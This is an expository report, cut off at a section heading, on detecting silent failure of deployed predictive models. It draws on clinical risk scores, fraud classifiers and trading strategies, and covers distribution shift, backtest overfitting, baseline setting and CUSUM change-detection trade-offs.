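# Detecting when a deployed model's learned regularities have stopped holding: methods from quantitative trading and machine learning

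## How a deployed model can fail without any visible fault

A predictive model is a program that people fit to past records and then use on new cases. A bank fits one to old card payments to detect fraud, a hospital to old patient files to find people at risk of serious illness, and a hedge fund to old prices to decide what to buy. Each relies on learned regularities, which are relations between inputs and outcomes that it picked up from past data. The outcome, or label, is the true result that a prediction can later be scored against, such as a confirmed fraud, a diagnosis, or a profit or loss.

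*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) states that knowledge from machine learning is valid only while the regularities in the training data hold in the real world. These regularities can stop holding without causing a software fault. For example, a fraud model that no longer matches how thieves work still reads each payment and returns a well-formed score within milliseconds. Checks on uptime, response time and error messages all pass because none of them compares the score with the actual outcome. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton observed that one would hope for well-designed software to give warnings when it meets unexpected inputs, but machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently".

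Nobody knows how often this happens. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning neither the monitoring nor the evaluation in place flagged them. The sample is small, was collected by one researcher, and cannot include failures that nobody noticed. In medicine, many operators are not set up to notice such failures. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

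### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients for their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. It trained version 2.5 of the score on records from 2016 and deployed it in January 2019. The score is a percentile rank, and several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked them against what had happened by the following March. Their published rates give this picture:

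| Scores of December | Average predicted risk | Actual outcome rate | Flagged patients who had the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

The precision of the flag (fourth column) fell by 4 percentage points. Kolla and colleagues put the increase in false positives at 18,288 people. The score always flags about a tenth of patients, so when fewer patients went to hospital or died, the share of all patients correctly flagged fell by 0.4 percentage points and the share correctly left unflagged rose by the same amount. Accuracy, the sum of these two shares, did not change. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient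 who did not. It also stayed stable, so a team monitoring only accuracy or AUC would have missed the fall in precision.

Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, when office visits, telehealth use and hospital admissions all changed. The pandemic can only be part of the explanation, because the largest single drop in precision came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The outcome window for the December 2019 scores closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals. The study's two shorter comparisons, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, do not cover that drop. Refitting the score without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

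*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a similar pattern in four clinical AI systems that ran unchanged for 18 to 24 months. In the first six months, the AUC of the system that predicted transfers to intensive care slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The model still ranked patients by risk almost as well as before, but its predicted risks had become too extreme, since a slope below 1 means they are spread more widely than the real ones.

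A conspicuous change in a model's output can be just as hard to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more alerts may have been the right response. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot show whether the model had failed.

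### Changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them

A classifier tries to learn P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome Y given the inputs X. Three kinds of change in the data can affect the classifier.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for the elderly. Its risk model now scores more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given set of test results is at the same risk as before. A model that learned the relation well across all ages still predicts each patient's risk as accurately as it did. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) compares a flexible curve and a straight line fitted to the same curved relation. When the inputs shift along that relation, the flexible curve still predicts well, but the straight line can do badly because it only approximated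 the relation locally.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this assumption where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the example of flu and coughing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. If 2% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 14% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to 10%, that chance rises to 47%. A model trained before the outbreak still ranks coughers above non-coughers, but its probabilities of flu are far too low. If the new rate is known, Bayes' rule can correct them without retraining. The corrected probability of each outcome is its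 old probability times the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Terminology varies. Dolin and colleagues use "concept shift" only when P(X) stays fixed, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". Under the broader definition used here, the flu outbreak is also a concept shift because it changed what a cough indicated.

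Of these, only concept shift is bound to do damage. If a model's probabilities were right before, they are now wrong for the inputs whose relation to the outcome changed. Its yes-or-no decisions may still be right, though. For example, a payment whose chance of being fraudulent rises from 70% to 90% should be blocked either way. Covariate shift is often harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, reports four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which five standard detectors all distinguished the new inputs from the old with an AUC of at least 0.9, yet accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm. That threshold was 4.84 percentage points, so a loss of 3 or 4 points would still have counted as harmless, even though many operators would care about it.

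The veterans' score was affected by more than a covariate shift. Its average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, so under the old relation the patients' records implied the same average risk in both years. But the actual rate fell by a fifth. That points to a change in P(Y|X), although Kolla and colleagues did not measure the relation directly.

For someone deciding when to raise an alarm, a shift's effect matters more than its type. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for distinguishing harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shifts from label shifts. A shift is harmful, in this sense, if it raises the model's error beyond a tolerance set in advance.

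### A trading strategy as a deployed predictor

Quantitative traders face a similar problem. A systematic strategy uses prices, company accounts or other data to predict which assets will do better than others, then buys and sells accordingly. Its outcomes are profits and losses. Before committing money, the firm tests the strategy on past data, which is called a backtest.

Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to common market factors does not explain. The main factor is the rise and fall of the whole stock market, which an investor can get exposure to cheaply through an index fund. If a fund earns 12% in a year when its market exposure alone would have earned 9%, its alpha for that year is 3%. Alpha measures what the strategy's learned regularity is worth, and alpha decay is the loss of that value over time.

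The usual measure of a trading strategy's quality is the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. His list of *Articles and Papers* describes it as a "measure of return per unit of risk". It is the yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of returns). A strategy that earns 10% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

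Traders also speak of regimes, periods in which the statistical properties of the environment stay roughly constant. Years of low, stable interest rates are one regime, and a period of rapid rate rises is another. A strategy fitted in the first regime may receive unfamiliar inputs in the second (covariate shift), familiar inputs that no longer lead to the same outcomes (concept shift), or both.

### Four reasons for poor live results

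When a strategy or model does worse in use than in testing, the cause may be bad luck. If bad luck doesn't explain the decline, there are four other possible causes, which need different remedies.

**The regularity was never real.** Anyone who tries enough rules on the same data will find some that fit by accident, which is known as overfitting. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated and worthless strategies on ten years of returns, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 by chance alone. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) found that live returns were lower than backtested returns in nearly every asset class. In machine learning, a held-out test set catches much of this because test cases are plentiful, while a trader has only one market history. Some failures still get through. Kopanitsa describes a pneumonia detector that had picked up features peculiar to particular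 hospitals, passed its internal validation and then performed very differently elsewhere.

A deployed model can fail gradually. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months, so a detector becomes less effective without any immediate sign. In markets, competitors who learn of a profitable pattern trade on it until little profit is left. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tracked a strategy built on TimesFM, a forecasting model. Performance declined steadily throughout, and the publication of versions 1 and 2 caused no immediate break.

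In practice it is hard to separate fading from overfitting. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published stock-trading strategies and tested which traits predicted the fall in Sharpe ratio after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, but this is consistent with both explanations, since later researchers may have searched the data harder and later competitors may have started exploiting published strategies sooner. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily competitors could exploit a strategy added almost nothing. A good part of the apparent decay was therefore probably due to overfitting.

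The relations a model has learned can break abruptly, as when a policy change sets off a wave of new fraud tactics overnight. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines every drift by a start and an end. These coincide in an abrupt drift, while in a gradual drift the old and new relations coexist between them, with a growing share of cases following the new one. Some changes also reverse. Fraud patterns that spike around Black Friday return each year, and a team that retires its model in November may want it back in January.

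**The data feed or the software broke.** The regularity still holds in the world, but the model no longer receives its inputs properly or no longer applies what it learned. One hypothetical example, from the 2019 roadmap, is an upgraded sensor that rescales its readings internally, so that the same number now means something else. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists completeness, freshness and consistency among the properties that data-quality checks cover. Results from Kopanitsa's four systems suggest that such checks deserve attention. Missing inputs were correlated with worsening calibration in all four, while changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently correlated with it. These correlations do not prove that the missing inputs caused the worsening.

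A fault of this kind can be mistaken for a fading regularity for years. According to CBS News, a coding error entered the investment model of AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative fund manager in California, in April 2007. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011) found that the error had disabled a key component for managing risk. The firm's co-founder learned of it in June 2009 and told colleagues to keep quiet, and the firm blamed its weak results on other factors. Clients learned of the error in April 2010. It had affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost about $217 million.

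In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One change, made on March 26, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the tool kept losing its record of why it had done things. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem.

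### Two running examples

From here on, this report compares two hypothetical systems. The first is a trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, from a 10% excess return and 10% volatility. That ratio is respectable, since the 72 strategies that Falck and colleagues rebuilt averaged 0.98 over the periods used to discover them. The second is a fraud classifier with a 5% error rate. It judges only payments that an earlier filter has marked as suspicious, so fraud is common enough among them for an error rate to be meaningful.

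The trader learns the outcome every day, but each outcome carries very little information. If daily returns are independent and normally distributed, the working strategy loses money on 47.5% of trading days, compared with 50% for a strategy whose alpha has vanished, leaving an average excess return of zero. Even while it still works, the strategy has a losing year about one time in six.

The fraud team has much clearer evidence once outcomes are known. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the team would count around 100 errors among 1,000 payments with known outcomes, compared with an expected 50, give or take about 7, from a healthy model. But cardholders may need weeks to notice and dispute a charge, and the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Such delays are common in AI systems and vary widely in length. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, outcomes were known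 within one to three days for transfers to intensive care, but only after two to eight weeks for diagnoses in outpatient clinics.

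## Setting the performance to expect after deployment

A monitor compares live results with a baseline, the performance that a working model should show after deployment. The score that led the team to deploy the model, such as a classifier's test score or a strategy's backtest result, is usually too high to use as the baseline. The team picked the model because it scored well, and part of the score was luck. The score was also measured on past data, often from the same period as the training data.

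### How choosing the best candidate inflates its score

Suppose again that a firm tests 100 unrelated, worthless strategies, this time on five years of returns rather than ten. Their measured Sharpe ratios vary by chance around a true value of zero. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so here it is 0.45. The tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives a formula for how many standard errors above zero the best of N independent candidates should lie:

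(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates the result is about 2.5. The best of the worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, slightly more than the true ratio of the working strategy in the running example. With 25 years of data, it would still show a ratio of about 0.5.

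The same thing happens to classifiers on a smaller scale. If 100 independent classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and a team scores each on 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the highest measured accuracy will be about 92.4%. For the fraud classifier, the best of 100 versions with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured error rate of about 3.3%.

Real candidates are rarely independent or equally good. Variants of one design scored on the same cases share much of their random error, which makes the inflation smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of choosing the best option in an experiment, found the largest bias when samples were small and the options were nearly tied, and little bias when one option was clearly ahead.

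Reusing the same test cases lets the bias build up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and kept each rewrite that scored better on a small, fixed set of cases. They then measured the true accuracy on 600 other cases. The final score on the selection cases was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when there were 16 of them, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256.

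One correction is to test the backtest against a threshold higher than zero. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) sets the threshold at the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of many worthless strategies. In the example above, a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would exceed that threshold by less than one standard error. This test helps to decide whether a strategy has a real edge, but a baseline also needs an estimate of how large that edge is.

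To estimate how the winner will perform after deployment, the team can shrink its score towards the average of all candidates. The winner should keep a share s²/(s² + e²) of its lead over that average, where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e is the standard error of each score. Suppose the Sharpe ratios from 100 five-year backtests average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.54. Each has a standard error of 0.45, and since variances add, the standard deviation of true quality is about 0.3. The winner keeps 31% of its lead, so a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.5 becomes an expected ratio of just under 0.5. The firm needs the results of its failed candidates to make this calculation. When Hu and Tang shrank winners' leads this way, the average estimate came within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5 points without shrinking, although the estimate from any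 single run was imprecise.

### How far trading strategies fall short of their backtests

Live records show the size of the total discount, whatever its cause. Falck and colleagues used US stock data from 1963 to 2014 to study the 60 published strategies for which they could reproduce a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. The ratio was on average 43% lower after publication. At that rate, a strategy needs a published Sharpe ratio of about 1.75 to deliver the ratio of 1 in the running example.

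The discount should be larger for strategies that were published later or have more complex formulas. The expected fall grew by about 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Strategies whose formula needed at most two operations kept 92% of their Sharpe ratio on average, while more complicated ones kept 43%. The 92% is a rough figure because only about 15 strategies were in the simple group.

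Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez had earlier found a larger fall among strategies that investment banks sell to clients. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* reports that they compared backtests averaging 10.7 years with live records averaging 4.6 years for 215 strategies. The median fall in Sharpe ratio was 73%, and only 18 strategies matched their backtest. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives median Sharpe ratios of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) notes that the median fall was still 62% with windows of three years on each side of the launch, which leave out 2008 and 2009, so the financial crisis does not explain the result.

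*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* has the largest sample, with 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. It rescales all returns to a volatility of 10%, so a return of 4% means a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Average returns fell from 3.6% a year in the six months before launch to 1.5% in the six months after. With twelve-month periods, they fell from 4.1% to 1.0%. These figures exclude trading costs and strategies that the institutions tested but never launched, so the true discount is probably larger.

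The timing of the launch may also matter. The study sorted strategies into fifths by how well their type had done in the year before launch, compared with its long-run average. After launch, returns rose by 0.8 percentage points in the fifth that had done worst by that measure and fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths that had done best. The error margins are wide, and the study's regressions give less support for a timing effect than this comparison does. Among strategies of the same type and launch year, the effect on raw returns is indistinguishable from zero. When returns are measured against those of similar strategies, the coefficient is positive, which under the study's definition of decay would mean that strategies did better if they launched after a strong year for their type.

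The study also proposes subtracting about 5 points of expected return for each standard deviation by which conditions before launch exceeded their average. This deduction looks too large. If launch conditions are roughly normally distributed, the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so the gap in returns between them implies less than 2 points per standard deviation. In the study's worked example, a strategy with a 12% backtest that launches after unusually good conditions has an expected live return of about −6%. The smaller correction would give about −1%, so under either correction an exceptionally good final year before launch is a poor guide to the next year.

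### Testing on later data

Machine-learning teams often test on a random sample of their data. The test cases then come from the same weeks as the training cases, so the score measures performance on a period the model has already seen. *SEROA* (2026) scored three classifiers of encrypted internet traffic by their average performance over all classes. The scores were above 90% with a random split and about 75% when the test data came after the training data. In *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting diseases from breath samples, the AUC was on average 0.05 to 0.12 lower on later data.

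There is no standard correction for how much a random split overstates performance. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a random split overstated the AUC of three click-prediction models by about 0.014 against one test date, but by no more than 0.001 against another. The random split's larger training set may explain part of the first gap. The type of split can also change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) tested six models from two families on data from a Canadian coast guard ship, and the ranking of the families reversed when the test followed time order.

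A further problem with large language models is that their training data may describe the outcomes they are supposed to predict. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over two half-years in which the market rose by similar amounts. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 half-year than in the 2021 one. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4 and the five agents shared a model and a market. Li and colleagues also found direct evidence of memorisation, since GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered most questions about past prices and market events.

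For such models, only cases whose outcomes became known after training ended are a clean test. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how a test can look time-ordered without meeting this condition. Language models were asked to predict whether cancer trials would be completed, but only 4 of the 137 trials in the newest group first showed a final status after the training cutoff of Claude, one of the models tested. Vendors' stated cutoffs seem conservative, since the actual knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the stated date, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

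### How quickly models age

Testing a model on the month after training gives little information about how it will perform in its second year of use. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on every later period, then repeated this for many dates. One task was to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate image models scored about 93% on the period they had trained on and lost 14 percentage points on later years. The steadiest model lost only 7 points but started at 69%, so it was still less accurate on later years. On another task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost only about 3 points.

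Some models perform almost as well on newer data as on older data. When the protein model in *RegimeFormer* (2026) ranked the results of laboratory experiments, its rank correlation changed by an average of −0.006 from older to newer experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to +0.007. The whole interval was within the loss of 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

Medical models also degrade at different rates. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared ageing clinical models with a "newborn" model tested on data from the same year as its training data. After two years, a model designed to resist drift had lost 2.6% of its performance, and one trained on a single year's data had lost 11.5%. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes models of hospital deaths in Maryland that declined slowly but remained effective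 for more than a year.

### Building the baseline

The team first runs a time-ordered holdout test, training the model on data up to a cutoff date and testing it on later data. It leaves a gap between the two periods as long as outcomes usually take to arrive. Without the gap, the model would learn from outcomes that were still unknown when the test period began. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates shows how much performance varies and how fast it falls as the model ages.

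Splitting data by date can leave the same person or machine in both the training and test sets. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that 75% of loans and 95% of computer drives in its datasets had records on both sides of the dividing date. This overlap is fine for a fraud model that will keep serving the same cardholders. If the bank is about to add many new customers, it should also measure performance on cardholders who were absent from the training data.

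If the team used the holdout to choose between candidates, it needs to discount the winner's score as described above or rescore the winner on data that played no part in the choice. Fresh data removes the selection bias, but the score will still be noisy. Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh cases cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain.

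Next, before fixing the baseline, the team runs the model for a trial period under real conditions, which may include trading costs, late data feeds and other things missing from the historical data. In a silent trial, the fraud model scores payments but nobody acts on its scores. The bank can then learn what happened to payments the model would have blocked, as long as its existing system lets them through.

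How precisely a trial measures performance depends on the system. With 4,000 known outcomes, the fraud team can estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. A trader's one-year trial estimates the Sharpe ratio with a standard error of 1.0, as large as the ratio itself. If the discounted backtest gives a Sharpe ratio of 1 with a standard error of 0.3, the trial year gets only 8% of the weight when the two are combined. Even a year with no excess return would lower the baseline only to 0.92. The trader therefore learns more from the trial about costs and execution than about alpha.

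A trial can also fall in an unusual period or contain a fault. If the trial's result lies well outside the range from the holdouts, the team should find out why before adopting it as the baseline. Otherwise the baseline could include the effects of a fault such as a broken data feed.

The baseline needs an uncertainty range. Suppose the fraud team estimates its baseline from 1,000 payments and raises an alarm when the error rate on the next 1,000 is two standard errors higher. If the baseline were exact, a model whose performance hasn't changed would set off this alarm about 2% of the time. Because the baseline is an estimate, the chance is about 8%, averaged over possible estimates. If the team's estimate happens to be low, false alarms will be far more frequent.

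### Baselines that are too high or keep changing

A baseline taken straight from the winning test score can cause false alarms from the first day. The fraud classifier had a 3.3% error rate in testing, so a monitor using that baseline expects about 33 errors in 1,000 payments, give or take 6. The classifier's true error rate is 5%, so it makes about 50, and the monitor reports a serious decline even though the model has not changed. The team may then retrain it for no reason or learn to ignore the alarms.

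Updating the baseline continually causes the opposite problem. Suppose the classifier's error rate starts at 5% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month, and the monitor compares each month's 1,000 payments with the average of the previous three months. The expected difference settles at half a point, well below the alarm threshold of two standard errors, which is 1.6 points at first and 2.2 points when the error rate reaches 10%. The chance of an alarm in any one month is less than one in ten and does not grow as the model gets worse. Over the 20 months it takes the error rate to double, the team can expect only one or two scattered alarms, which it could dismiss as chance. Against a fixed baseline of 5%, the rise would typically pass two standard errors after about six months.

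The team should keep the baseline fixed until it deliberately changes the model or the way it measures outcomes, and keep the old baseline on record when it does. If its holdouts show that the error rate tends to reach 6% after a year, the team can use that forecast to plan when to retrain and to recognise unusually fast decay. But it should not raise the limit for harm, because a 6% error rate costs the bank just as much when the team expected it.

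## How quickly a failure can be detected

Even with a sound baseline, a monitor needs time to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. The false-alarm interval is the average time a monitor runs on a healthy model before it raises an alarm. The detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm makes false alarms less frequent but lengthens the detection delay.

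*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated data to show the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. The observations average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and after the 500th the average rises to 0.1, a change too small to see in a plot. The detection method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would react faster, but on the same data it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

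### How much evidence one observation carries

The more a failure changes a model's outcomes, the faster it can be detected. Suppose the fraud classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. An error is now 1.4 times as probable as before, and a correct decision 0.979 times as probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios measure the evidence for a change and can be added up across outcomes. Each error adds 0.34 to the total, and each correct decision subtracts 0.021. At the 7% error rate, the total grows by an average of 0.0038 per outcome. This average is D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outcome distributions after and before the change. While the classifier is healthy, errors are rarer and the total falls on average.

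For a trading strategy with normally distributed returns and steady volatility, D per year is half the square of the change in the Sharpe ratio. A fall from 1 to 0 gives a D of 0.5 a year, or about 0.002 per trading day. One day's return therefore carries about half as much evidence as one fraud outcome, and the fraud team may learn 1,000 outcomes a day.

### Why no method escapes the trade-off

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied the worst-case delay, which occurs when the timing of the change and the data before it make detection slowest. As Xie and colleagues explain, Lorden showed that for very long false-alarm intervals, no method can have a worst-case delay much below the logarithm of the interval, divided by D, and that CUSUM achieves this. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved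 that for intervals of any length, no other rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that observations are independent and the team knows their distribution before and after the change.

A proof in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) shows where the limit on detection speed comes from. Suppose a fraud monitor raises one false alarm in 20 years, or 7.3 million outcomes. In some stretch of 1,000 outcomes, it must then have at most a 1 in 7,300 chance of raising an alarm on a healthy model. If the model gets worse at the start of that stretch, the probability of each possible sequence of outcomes is multiplied by e raised to the evidence in that sequence. The evidence in 1,000 outcomes averages 3.8, which gives a factor of 43, so the chance of an alarm is still only about 1 in 170. It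 does not approach certainty until about 2,150 outcomes. This calculation is rough because some sequences contain much more evidence than average, but it applies to any monitor that sees only these outcomes.

Another rule can be better if the team measures delay differently. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, consider a monitor that restarts after every false alarm and runs for a long time before the change. The best rule in that case is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting date of the change instead of using only the most likely date. On real financial data, it seemed only slightly better than CUSUM.

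### Years for the trader, days for the fraud team

Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, gives formulas from which both averages follow. For a CUSUM with threshold h:

false-alarm interval = (e^h − h − 1) / D

detection delay = (h − 1 + e^−h) / D

The average interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the average detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, where D is 0.005, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lengthens the interval from about 140 observations to 880 and the delay from about 75 to 230. The alarm after 60 observations therefore came early by chance.

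The formulas are exact for a total that moves continuously, with constant drift and noise. Real data arrive in steps, so the total usually overshoots the threshold a little, which the formulas don't account for. The effect is small for daily returns, which typically move the total by about 0.06. The formulas are rough for yes-or-no outcomes, where a single error adds 0.34. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko give corrections for both formulas.

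The table applies the formulas to the running examples, allowing one false alarm in 20 years:

| System and change | D | Threshold h | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, Sharpe ratio 1 to 0 | 0.5 a year | 2.6 | 3.4 years |
| Strategy, Sharpe ratio 1 to 0.5 | 0.125 a year | 1.6 | 6.6 years |
| Classifier, errors 5% to 7%, 1,000 outcomes a day | 0.0038 per outcome | 10.2 | about 2,500 outcomes (2.5 days) |
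| Classifier, errors 5% to 7%, 100 audited cases a month | 0.0038 per outcome | 4.6 | about 950 outcomes (9 to 10 months) |
| Classifier, errors 5% to 10%, 100 audited cases a month | 0.021 per outcome | 6.2 | about 250 outcomes (2.5 months) |

The trader spends more than three years taking risk for no expected reward. The fraud team with 1,000 outcomes a day suffers about 50 extra errors before the alarm. With only 100 audited cases a month, the team needs fewer outcomes to detect the change, but they take far longer to collect. It needs fewer because 20 years contain only 24,000 outcomes, which leaves fewer opportunities for a false alarm and allows a lower threshold. In every case, the delay also includes the time it takes for an outcome to become known. If disputes take six weeks, the team with 1,000 outcomes a day gets its alarm six weeks and two and a half days after the change.

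Traders have reached the same conclusion by simulation. Robot Wealth's *Why You Can’t Tell if Your Strategy “Stopped Working” (Statistically Speaking)* (2025) describes a strategy that earns 10% a year with 20% volatility for five years and then earns nothing, on average, for a month. In Robot Wealth's *Statistically Significant and Chronically Late*, a standard test comparing the last month with the earlier years gives a significant result in 5.35% of 10,000 runs of this simulation, about as often as it would if nothing had changed. The test does so poorly because, by the formulas, one month supplies only about 0.01 of evidence. Detection is faster for very good strategies. If a Sharpe ratio falls from 3 to 0, the average delay is less than ten months, so Robot Wealth goes too far in arguing that such tests are useless on any timescale a trader cares about.

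If the trader accepted one false alarm every 5 years instead of every 20, the detection delay would halve to 1.7 years. The fraud team would gain less, since even one false alarm a year would only cut its delay from about 2,500 outcomes to 1,650. Monitors of a model's inputs have a similar trade-off. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), stricter thresholds gave three drift detectors fewer false alarms over 30 days but made them less sensitive to real drift.

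Even when false alarms are 20 years apart on average, a healthy strategy has roughly a one in three chance of one in its first ten years, and a firm running 50 independent models should expect two or three a year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a method can have a long average interval and still have a substantial chance of an early false alarm, if it goes long enough without one the rest of the time. They therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm by any given date. For an average interval of 20 years, their limit for the first year is 5%.

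All these delays apply when the team knows the healthy error rate exactly. When it knows only a range, Ram and Ramdas show that the limit depends on the D measured from the healthy distribution in that range closest to the failing one. Suppose the trial period established the 5% rate only to within 0.7 percentage points. To keep the false-alarm interval at 20 years even if the true rate is 5.7%, the team must use a D of 0.0015, which raises the delay from about 2,500 outcomes to 5,600.

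The team may also not know what a failure will look like. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas built a detector that works without knowledge of the data's distribution before or after the change, and it still reaches Lorden's limit if there is enough data from before the change. With earlier detectors of this kind, the delay could grow with the square root of the false-alarm interval, which is much faster than the logarithmic growth of Lorden's limit.

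### How traders get more evidence from the same period

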